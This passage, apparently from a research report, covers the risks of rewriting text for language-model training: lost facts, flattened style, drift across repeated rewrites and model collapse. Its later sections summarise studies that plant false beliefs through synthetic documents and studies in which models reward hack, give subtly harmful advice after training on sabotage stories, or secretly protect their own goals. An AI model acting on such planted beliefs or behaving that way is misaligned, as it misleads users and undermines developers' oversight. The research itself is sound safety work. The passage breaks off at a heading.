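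Rewriting can also get a page past a quality filter that rejected the original. In *RePro*, 63.5 per cent of the rewritten text that passed the filter came from pages that had failed it, compared with 42.5 per cent for WRAP and 31.0 per cent for plain prompting. The method is meant to recover such pages, and much of the recovered text is useful. But the filter rates the writing and doesn't check the facts, so rewriting can bring a mistake from a badly written page into a corpus that would otherwise have excluded it. Yu and Xiong didn't measure how many of the recovered pages contained false statements.

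### Flattened style

A rewrite can keep every claim but lose the author's style, which matters because a model trained on the rewrite learns from its style too. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) measured this loss on 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from oral histories, written recollections, Reddit and other online posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. The prompts asked the model to improve the story, only to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice.

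The study tracked 13 markers of style, such as word length, vocabulary variety and the frequency of contractions. Under the "improve" prompt, each marker moved in the same direction for all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31 per cent and words such as "I" and "my" by 9 per cent. Commas rose by 67 per cent, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 per cent.

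To compare the size of such different changes, van Nuenen used Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation, which expresses how much the values normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The table gives the average size of d over the 13 markers, ignoring its direction:

| Rewriter | "Improve" | "Rewrite" | "Preserve the voice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
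| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

Dropping the word "improve" from the prompt made little difference, so the models polish text without being asked. Asking them to preserve the voice reduced the average change by 32 per cent, but most markers still moved in the same direction. The request was better at limiting what models add, such as emotional words, than what they remove, such as "I" and "my".

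The stories also became more alike. A program matched each rewrite to whichever of the 300 originals was closest in style. It picked the right source for 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 per cent of Claude's and 1.0 per cent of Gemini's, against 0.3 per cent by chance. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 stylistic measures.

van Nuenen concluded that the changes were mainly in form, because the rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for similarity in meaning to their sources, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. As with WRAP's similarity test, a score for a whole text says little about single claims. Another of the study's own findings suggests that some content did change. Words and phrases that state a cause, such as "because" and "as a result", became less common (d = −0.47), while abstract nouns such as "realization" became more common. "Two stopped because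 of headaches" gives a reason, and "Two participants withdrew, reporting headaches" leaves the reader to infer it.

Personal stories have more voice to lose than most web pages, and van Nuenen chose the 13 markers in advance from earlier research on style, so other features may behave differently. But SynPro shows a similar narrowing on ordinary web text, along with changes in meaning, when the rewriter was untrained. Yu and Xiong sorted 500 documents into eight groups by meaning and checked whether each rephrased version stayed in its source's group. The share that did was 99.2 per cent with their trained rewriter but only 42.2 per cent with the untrained one. The untrained rewriter's text was also more predictable to a language model, with fewer of the unusual passages found in human writing.

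### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

These studies differ in what they count, which model does the rewriting, what it is asked to write and who judges the result.

| Study | Unit counted | Rewriter | Format | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Xiong (RePro) | Key points of the source | Trained model, 4 billion parameters | Rephrased web pages | Language model |
| Yu and Xiong (SynPro) | Whole outputs | 1 billion parameters, untrained and trained | Questions and answers | Small fine-tuned model |
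| Asgari and colleagues | Invented and missing statements | Language models for medical use | Medical summaries | Clinical experts |
| Graf and colleagues | Documents that keep a given claim | GPT-4o-mini | Wikipedia-style paraphrases | GPT-4.1 |
| van Nuenen | Markers of style | Three commercial models | Personal stories | None (calculated from the text) |

The unit alone can change a rate several times over. Suppose a rewriter gets each key point wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On a page with ten key points, the chance of at least one error is

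1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

so the same rewriter has an error rate of 5 per cent by key point and 40 per cent by page. In practice, errors cluster on difficult pages, which would bring the second figure down, but the two would remain far apart. The 95 per cent in *RePro* and the 96.1 per cent in SynPro therefore look alike by coincidence. One is the share of source points that survive, and the other is the share of outputs in which the judge found nothing wrong.

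The kinds of error possible depend on the output format. A paraphrase can omit any claim in the source, but a question-and-answer pair may cover only one or two claims, and leaving out the rest doesn't count as an omission. An answer must also state a specific fact, so a small model has more chances to be plainly wrong than when it rewords an existing sentence. Dutta and colleagues scored podcast turns from 1 to 5, and those scores can't be turned into an error rate without a rule for which ones count as errors.

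Judges also differ in skill and strictness. The judge and the check on names differed widely on SynPro's improvement, even though both were applied to the same 1,000 documents. A clinical expert may accept a standard inference that a language model marks as unsupported, or notice a wrong artery that the model misses.

Hallucination rates in medical summarisation vary widely for such reasons. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting these studies, cites rates from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. A developer can't apply a rate from that range to a new corpus, and has to check a sample of the corpus to estimate its errors. Comparisons between rewriters are sound when one study runs them on the same documents with the same judge, as Yu and Xiong did.

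## What happens when rewritten text is rewritten again

The error rates above are for a single rewrite of a source document. If a developer rewrites the result, and keeps doing so, the rewrites form a chain. Drift is the growing distance between the text and the original as the chain gets longer.

An early error persists because each later pass works only from the previous version. Suppose the first pass over the sleep passage changes "54 of them slept longer" to "64 of them slept longer". The second pass repeats 64, and a third might then write that more than half of the adults on the drug slept longer. That sentence is faithful to the second version, since 64 of 120 is 53 per cent, and only a comparison with the original would expose the error. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) models repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only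 on the current one.

A pipeline with several stages can easily rewrite the same text more than once. One model might clean a page, another turn the clean version into questions and answers, and a third build a dialogue from the answers. Some web pages are already a model's rewrite of another page, so the first rewrite can happen before the developer collects the text.

### A simple model of drift

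If each pass keeps a share r of the claims in its source, then after n passes

coverage = r^n

A rewriter that keeps 98 per cent of the content in each pass would retain 90 per cent of the original after five passes, 82 per cent after ten and 67 per cent after twenty. This calculation assumes that every claim is equally likely to disappear in each pass, that losses in one pass don't depend on earlier losses, and that lost claims never return.

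In practice some claims are more fragile than others, so the decline slows as the fragile ones disappear and the remaining claims are mostly the safer ones. Suppose half the claims are never lost and each of the others has a 4 per cent chance of disappearing in each pass. On average, 98 per cent of claims survive the first pass and 72 per cent survive twenty passes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96^20).

One omission can also lead to others. If a pass drops the placebo result from the sleep passage, later versions can't include a comparison of the two groups. The researchers' caution may then look like an unexplained aside, which a later pass might cut.

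### The broken telephone experiments

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested chains of up to 100 rounds, in each of which a model translated an English text into another language and back. The 450 texts were passages of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and the intermediate languages were French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai. The main experiments used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and some of the longer chains also used Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each version for faithfulness to the original.

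In one news story, a lorry driver is fined after slabs fall from his vehicle and wreck a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, the car's value had become the amount of the fine, and a bus had received it, in dollars. After 50 rounds the 50,000 was compensation instead of a fine, and after 100 it was money received by a small car following an explosion.

On news articles, the faithfulness score fell four to five times as fast when the intermediate language was Thai as when it was French. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely a language resembles English and how much of it the models saw in training. Chains that combined languages and models did much worse. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the original text supported only 5.4 per cent of the claims after ten rounds and 4 per cent after 100. Nearly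 all the damage happened in the first ten rounds, which contain 50 separate translations.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried rephrasing without translation on 30 news articles, telling the models to preserve the full meaning. The wording drifted from the original quickly and the facts more steadily, and the faithfulness score had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Chains that used all three models lost the most.

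A stricter prompt and a lower temperature both reduced the losses. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token. With the temperature close to zero, faithfulness in a French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. This makes sense because a model at near-zero temperature gives almost the same output every time it receives the same text, so once it returns a text unchanged, it will keep doing so. The stable text can still contain every error from the earlier rounds.

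Newer models also drift. Kopanov and Atanasova (2026), in *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*, sent 200 passages through ten rounds of translation with Google Translate, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano. They found three patterns: most of the damage came in the early rounds, the text kept drifting, or it settled into a fixed version. The output stayed fluent while its meaning changed, and the best set-up scored only 0.646 out of 1 on xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. They also found that xCOMET marks down legitimate paraphrases, which accounts for part of the shortfall.

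### Drift with a direction

Repeated rewriting can also push texts in the same direction. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier work in which the toxicity, positivity and difficulty of texts settled towards typical values over successive rewrites. For factual text, losing caution is a more serious problem. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

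Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the medical sentences after one pass and 40 per cent after five. If each pass had independently affected a fifth of the remaining sentences, the figure after five would have been 67 per cent, so this chain, too, changed more slowly than the simple model predicts. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first pass.

Belem and colleagues also found that always choosing the most probable token, the equivalent of zero temperature, made the changes in certainty worse. This doesn't contradict the broken telephone result, which measured whether each claim was supported, not how confidently the text stated it. The most probable wording may be the more confident one. A developer who lowers the temperature to protect the facts should therefore also check that the rewrite keeps words such as "may" and "possibly".

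### DELEGATE-52

The largest test of repeated changes to documents is DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft benchmark that Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) describe in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, crystallography files and sheet music. Each editing task is paired with one that reverses it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so any difference is the model's error.

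A separate program for each kind of document compares the content and ignores harmless changes of form. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. Each test chains ten round trips, or 20 edits, and the model starts each edit with no record of the earlier ones.

All 19 models lost content over the 20 edits, about 50 per cent on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25 per cent. Python code was the only domain in which most models kept at least 98 per cent of the content. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly corrupted it, which is harder to notice because the document stays the same length and looks complete.

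These scores allow a test of the simple model. The predictions below assume that every round trip keeps the same share of content as the first:

| Model | Kept after one round trip (%) | Predicted after ten (%) | Measured after ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39.4 | 64.1 |
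| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41.1 | 48.3 |

Gemini's 96.8 per cent for a pair of edits is equivalent to about 98.4 per cent for each edit, close to the 98 per cent in the earlier calculation. The formula fits Gemini well for the first six round trips, after which it predicts 82.3 per cent and the measured figure is 83.9. Gemini's losses then slow down. For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, the formula overstates the loss from the second round trip onwards. GPT-5 at first lost content faster than the formula predicts, and its total loss fell below the prediction only from the seventh round trip. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so results from a single round trip are a poor predictor of results from a long chain.

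The averages also don't show how suddenly the damage happens. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a document lost at least 10 points in one round trip, and these failures caused more than 80 per cent of the total loss. With Gemini, 38 per cent of chains had at least one critical failure. A typical document therefore goes through several rounds almost unchanged and then loses a large part at once, so checking only a few early rounds would give a developer false confidence.

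Longer documents lose more, and the gap widens with more edits. After two edits, GPT-5.4 kept 97.3 per cent of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 per cent for documents of about 10,000. After 20 edits, the figures were 91.4 and 59.9 per cent. Giving the models tools for running code and editing files didn't help, and GPT-5.4's final score was lower with them, at 68.3 per cent compared with 71.5.

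Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper attracted attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. The benchmark measures how well documents keep their content, not whether a task succeeded or a user was satisfied. The researchers' tool set-up was also simpler than commercial systems, which can limit the damage by checking each step. The note gives losses of 19 to 34 per cent for strong models, which matches the range for the benchmark's five best, and under 1 per cent for Python.

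The loss rates don't apply directly to rewritten training text. Splitting and reassembling a ledger is harder than rephrasing a paragraph, and the models also had 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of irrelevant documents in their context. Models have also improved since GPT-4o, which kept 14.7 per cent after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5 per cent. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after the study and probably lose less. The finding that losses come in rare, large jumps is more likely to apply to rewritten training text than any particular percentage.

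### Model collapse

In drift, the text changes while the rewriter stays the same. Model collapse is a different process, in which a developer trains each new model on the output of the previous one, so the models themselves get worse.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this process "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023). They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the cycle. Later models predicted real text less well. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

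Rare material disappears first because a sample of documents can miss it by chance. Suppose a model mentions a certain disease in one document out of 1,000. If it writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions the disease. The successor would then learn nothing about it and could not pass it on.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that such experiments throw away the earlier data at every generation, which developers have no reason to do. They worked out the consequences for linear regression, a kind of model simple enough for exact calculation. If each new dataset replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the error after the first. If developers keep the original data and add each new dataset to it, the error is at most

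1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first. After ten generations, the error is therefore ten times as large with replacement and at most 1.55 times as large with accumulation. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. Small language models behaved in a similar way in their experiments.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues disputed that this settles the matter. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), also a mathematical study of regression, showed that a model can stop improving as its training set grows even if only 1 per cent of the data is model-written. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues replied in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that researchers were using "model collapse" in eight different senses, and that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions unlike those in practice.

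Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Both mathematical results can hold, because an error that stops growing can still be larger than the error from human data alone. The pretraining experiments described earlier are more useful evidence for developers who rewrite, and in them mixtures of originals and rewrites beat originals alone. But those experiments cover only one generation of rewriting and don't rule out a slow decline over many.

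Rewriting has some protection against collapse because every text starts from a source document, but rewriters tend to drop details such as a rare disease. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026), three small models rephrased hospital notes. Classifiers trained on the rephrased notes predicted deaths in hospital about as well as those trained on the originals, but were 4 to 10 per cent worse at choosing among 8,000 detailed diagnosis codes, which depend on small facts. Keeping the original documents in the training mixture guards against both this loss and collapse.

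### Making every version from the original

A developer who wants twenty versions of a document should make all of them from the original. If the rewriter keeps 98 per cent of the claims, each version would then have 98 per cent coverage. In a chain, where each version is rewritten from the last, the simple model gives 67 per cent coverage for the twentieth version and an average of 81 per cent over all twenty. Separate versions also tend to lose different claims, so a claim missing from one is likely to appear in others, whereas a claim lost in a chain is missing from every later version.

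When a pipeline needs several stages, such as turning a page into questions and answers and then into a dialogue, the model that writes the dialogue can receive the original page along with the questions and answers, and the final check can compare the dialogue with the page. If each stage is checked only against the one before it, losses can build up unnoticed. For example, if three stages each keep 95 per cent of the claims they receive, each could pass its own check, but the final text would have only about 86 per cent of the original claims.

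Developers usually rewrite long documents in pieces, which can preserve more facts but also introduce errors. In Liu and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B kept only 31 per cent of the facts in notes of more than 2,000 words when it rewrote each note whole, and 79 per cent when it worked in pieces of about 150 words. Working in pieces lowered its faithfulness score from 90 to 87 per cent, because the model sometimes filled in context that it couldn't see.

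When a document is rewritten in pieces, the rewriter can be given the earlier part as context, as the Kimi team does. But if that earlier part is the rewriter's own output, the pieces form a small chain within one document. Suppose the rewriter changes the 120 adults in the sleep trial to 102 in the first piece. A later piece may then report that 54 of 102, or more than half, slept longer. A 5,000-token document split into 256-token pieces has about 20 links in its chain. The damage should be smaller than in a full chain of 20 rewrites, because each piece still has its own source text and errors can spread only through details that carry over, such as names, totals and abbreviations. A developer can avoid most of this damage by supplying the earlier part in its original wording, adding only the last rewritten sentence so that the pieces join smoothly.

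## What a model learns from distorted or invented text

Training processes wrong sentences the same way as right ones, but whether an error changes the model's behavior depends largely on how often the training text repeats it and on what the model has already learned about the subject. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model on a falsehood.

### Training on a chosen falsehood

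In synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer picks a statement, has a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and scripts that treat it as true, and then trains an existing model further on them. Researchers mostly use the method to prepare safety tests. For instance, they might try to make a model believe that nobody is testing it and then watch how it behaves.

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a pipeline for planting false facts in a model. For each false fact, Claude Opus 4.8 writes several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is beyond dispute, and lists eighteen kinds of document that might mention it. Claude Sonnet 5 then writes the documents in different lengths and styles. Some state the fact outright, while others mention it in passing or take it for granted. A final editing pass removes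 hedges and any hint of the true fact. The researchers used 10,000 such documents to plant one fact in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

They then tested whether the model used the false fact in its reasoning or only repeated it. One false fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. They asked the model for a travel itinerary suited to the capital's climate and altitude, or for a rough estimate of its height above sea level. In harder tests, the question assumed the true fact, or a user insisted twice that the model was wrong.

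Models trained on a single fact in this way held to it better under such pressure than models that only had the fact in their prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also used a technique that estimates which words a model's internal state points towards as it answers. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often when it dealt with a false fact. After the model was trained on a fact, this sign disappeared for that fact but remained for other falsehoods.

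Their own method aims to avoid a new training run for every fact. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, placing each fact in a marked part of the prompt before its document. They then tested the model by putting new false facts in the same place. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. The new facts were not in the training data, so the model had learned to treat statements in that position as knowledge in general. When challenged, it abandoned the false facts more easily than models trained on a single fact did. Facts that clash with basic knowledge, such as light being slower than sound, were among the hardest to instil.

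Sutradhar and Roger mention as a limitation, without giving a figure, that models acted on a false fact more often when it was worded in a narrative style. They also found that models trained on a single invented fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones. They tested this by asking whether names such as Hogwarts, or made-up places such as the Ondari River, were real. The models' scores on three standard benchmarks hardly moved, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the damage.

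### Beliefs that fail to shape later learning

A model can pass all these tests of belief and still learn from later training as if it believed the opposite. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) showed this with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to cheat this way sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Earlier researchers had prevented this by telling the model in its training prompts that the cheating was acceptable. Jose and Stastny asked whether the model could learn this from documents beforehand.

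Researchers generated about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weak tests. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text. Afterwards the model described reward hacking more favourably than the original model did, including in debates and when it judged its own cheating. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which a program could pass by quitting before the tests ran.

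The models learned to cheat almost every time, and the documents made the wider misbehaviour worse. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether a model would frame a colleague to expand its own role. The average ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in training runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without them. Models that received the documents' message in their prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

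Documents did influence later learning when they taught a link that the model didn't already have. In another experiment, 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge ethical questions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on them judged by consequences far more often, while the original model's answers barely changed. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, documents can add an association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. They tested one model in one environment, and they note that 200 million tokens is very little next to the hundreds of billions or trillions used in pretraining.

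If facts behave like attitudes in this respect, a rewriter's mistake about a familiar subject should affect the model less than a mistake about a small trial in Leeds, because the model has read much more about the familiar subject elsewhere. Direct questions are also an unreliable test of how much an error has affected the model, since the documents changed what it said about reward hacking but not how it learned from reward hacking.

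### What an assistant picks up from human characters

*Story Imprinting* tested whether the invented parts of a story can also change a model. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which a knowledgeable person helps someone with an everyday task. In some, the person seeking help turns rude, and the helper responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. None of the stories is about an AI. An automated tester then held 1,440 conversations with each model on topics the stories hadn't covered. The user became rude in half of them and stayed polite in the other half.

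When 100 of the 6,000 stories (1.7 per cent) were sabotage stories, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. With no sabotage stories, the rate for rude users was 0.9 per cent. The pattern was similar in Kimi K2.6, although that model started from a higher rate.

In another experiment, only the narration carried the trait. A helper gave good advice about spreadsheets throughout, but the narrator's description of hands, posture and mood suggested that the helper liked or disliked the work. The researchers removed any story that stated a preference openly. They then asked the trained assistant to choose between two tasks:

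| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support (%) | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 38 |
| Neutral narration | 43 | 36 |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66 | 61 |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16 | 32 |

The assistant's choices followed the narration, and the liking spread to logic puzzles, which no story had mentioned.

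The assistant adopted some characters' habits more often than others'. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it adopted the dismissive characters' habit more often. In stories that differed only in the name of a university on a mug or sweatshirt, the assistant adopted the habits of characters from elite universities 49.6 per cent of the time and those of other characters 21.7 per cent of the time.

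The researchers suggest that training links a behaviour to the model's internal state at a certain point in the story, such as when someone has just insulted a helpful adviser. If an ordinary chat puts the model in a similar enough state, it would then behave the same way. On this account, it matters little that the character is human, and in the researchers' preliminary tests, AI characters didn't produce much stronger effects.

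A faithfulness check on the story would miss Maya's manner, which isn't a claim about the trial, but manner is what models learned from the spreadsheet stories. Maya also resembles an assistant, since she is knowledgeable and helpful. If a rewriter wrote thousands of stories in which characters like her confidently overstate research findings, a model trained on them might learn to overstate findings as well as learning the wrong ones. The researchers didn't test this, and their training data consisted almost entirely of stories. When they mixed the stories with text resembling pretraining data, the effect on a base model, one without assistant training, was much weaker.

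### Stories and direct descriptions of good behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, a scale closer to real pretraining, and varied only the text about AI. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful choice. In one, an AI designing its successor must decide whether the successor will adopt the goals its developers specified or secretly protect the AI's own.

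For 2,671 of the scenarios, other models wrote research papers, news articles, lectures and other documents about AI systems in similar situations. The AI chose well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Either set made up about 1 per cent of the training text. No documents were written for the remaining 1,503 scenarios, which were used to test whether the effect carried over.

| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios with matching documents (%) | Harmful choices, other scenarios (%) |
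|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction. One collection had 5,219 public domain stories, 881 million tokens, rewritten to include a good AI. In their version of *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other collection had 28,872 new stories, 346 million tokens, about a virtuous being who follows a list of principles and is identified by a special marker instead of a name. They trained models on each collection during midtraining, the last part of pretraining. The models' other training text contained little about AI.

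Without any additions, such a model made the harmful choice in 31 per cent of the scenarios with matching documents. About 500 million tokens of direct descriptions in midtraining cut this to 2 per cent, and both story collections did far worse. The larger collection had more tokens than the direct descriptions, so a shortage of text can't explain the gap. The stories with the special marker had some effect when the prompt told the model it was that being.

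Tice and colleagues offer several explanations. The direct documents described the same kinds of high-stakes decision as the test, while the stories were mostly about ordinary adventures, and a model of this size may not be able to apply lessons from the stories to those decisions. Much of each story was also about plot, scenery and other characters, whereas nearly every sentence of the direct documents was about the AI's conduct.

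The comparison can't separate these causes, because the direct documents came from the test questions. The gains extended to scenarios without matching documents, but those scenarios used the same two-choice format and covered similar dangers. *Story Imprinting* found large effects from stories built around conversations much like those in its tests, so closeness to the test probably explains much of the difference. Lowet and Kurzeja's stories about an AI character are closer to that design.

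### New answers from old web pages

How a rewriter recasts a page can also change its effect on a model, even when the subject stays the same. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in web text. They identified internal features that grow stronger when fine-tuning on harmful advice makes a model misbehave, then searched a million web documents for those that activate the features most. Many of the documents they found were about villains, domination and manipulation, and came from blogs and fan pages.

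The team turned these documents into training examples in two ways. In the lighter version, a model wrote a question to suit each document, and GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter from the text while keeping its content and tone. Vetter and colleagues call this "reformatted", but it is close to what this report calls light rephrasing. In the heavier version, GPT-4o-mini used the document as a starting point for a new question and answer. The team fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples of each kind and asked them eight open questions, 30 times each. A judge model then counted the answers that were coherent but clearly at odds with human values.

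These are the results for Gemma 3 27B at the highest learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters:

| Fine-tuning examples | Misaligned answers (%) | Incoherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected documents, lightly cleaned | 4.58 | 32.08 |
| New question-and-answer pairs from selected documents | 10.42 | 9.58 |
| Random documents | 1.67 | 37.08 |
| New question-and-answer pairs from random documents | 3.96 | 8.75 |

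Training on the new pairs clearly increased misbehaviour while leaving the model coherent, whereas the cleaned documents mostly made it incoherent. Pairs from the selected documents produced more misbehaviour than pairs from random ones, so the subject matter also contributed. Training on deliberately harmful advice had a much larger effect, with rates of 25 to 35 per cent in the same model.

Part of the gap between the cleaned documents and the new pairs comes from how misaligned answers are counted. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, which lowers the rate for a model that often produces nonsense. Among coherent answers only, the rates would be about 6.7 per cent (4.58 out of 67.92) for the cleaned documents and 11.5 per cent (10.42 out of 90.42) for the new pairs, a smaller but still clear difference.

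Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format of the answers or the phrasing of model-written text caused the difference. The cleaned documents also followed a question, so adding a question isn't enough. Unlike most web pages, an answer written for the purpose replies directly to the question before it. Model-written text may also be easier for another model to learn from.

Another possibility would matter more to a developer who reformats documents. A rewriter may keep every fact and still change what the text teaches, by changing who expresses the view. A blog post about a manipulative character describes someone else. When GPT-4o-mini turned such a post into an assistant's reply, under instructions to keep the dark tone and add no warnings, the assistant itself could become the speaker. Vetter and colleagues suggest something similar, that fine-tuning attaches a persona the model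 already has to the assistant's role. A page that explains how a fraudster thinks should therefore become an answer about fraudsters, not an answer in a fraudster's voice.

Each condition had only one training run, and the 10.42 per cent is 25 of 240 answers. In a combined analysis of four comparisons across two models, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with pairs from selected documents as with pairs from random ones, but only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant on its own.

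*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) seems to point the other way. It compares Llama 3.1 8B models trained either on documents that link good AI assistants with compassion for animals or on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77 per cent and the model trained on pairs scored 40 per cent. However, the first model learned from 27 times as many tokens (5.12 million against 0.19 million), because training on the pairs counted only the answers, so the result doesn't establish which format is stronger.

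### What later training does to planted text

Fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned from earlier text. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, the documents' advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The good behaviour that Tice and colleagues instilled lasted better. They compared their model, after fine-tuning on millions of conversations, with a model pretrained on ordinary text. When both were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, their model made the harmful choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the other.

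Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how little contrary evidence it takes to undo what a model learns from invented documents. They invented a trading world in which a model chooses ships for voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which the two policies lead to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time.

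The team then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with examples that favoured profit over the charter. The rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent, but in conversation the model could still state the rules and endorsed them as much as before. In the opposite test, a few examples that favoured the charter reduced profit-seeking from 92 to 46 per cent.

Describing rules without giving examples also had a limited effect. Two of the seven rules appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning. Training on the documents raised compliance with these rules from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' examples of those rules in use with general descriptions.

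A modest amount of sound fine-tuning can outweigh a bad disposition that a model learned from its documents, which is reassuring for rewritten text. But the model still knew the charter after it had stopped acting on it, and it may well retain false statements about the world in the same way.

The timing of the text also matters. Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AI either throughout training (5.5 billion tokens) or only in the last 1 per cent of it (500 million tokens). The model that saw them only at the end made the harmful choice in 74 per cent of scenarios, compared with 51 per cent for the model that saw them throughout. After fine-tuning, the rates fell to 46 per cent and 27 per cent, while a model with no added documents made the harmful choice 35 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training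 to correct.

### Planted falsehoods and accidental errors

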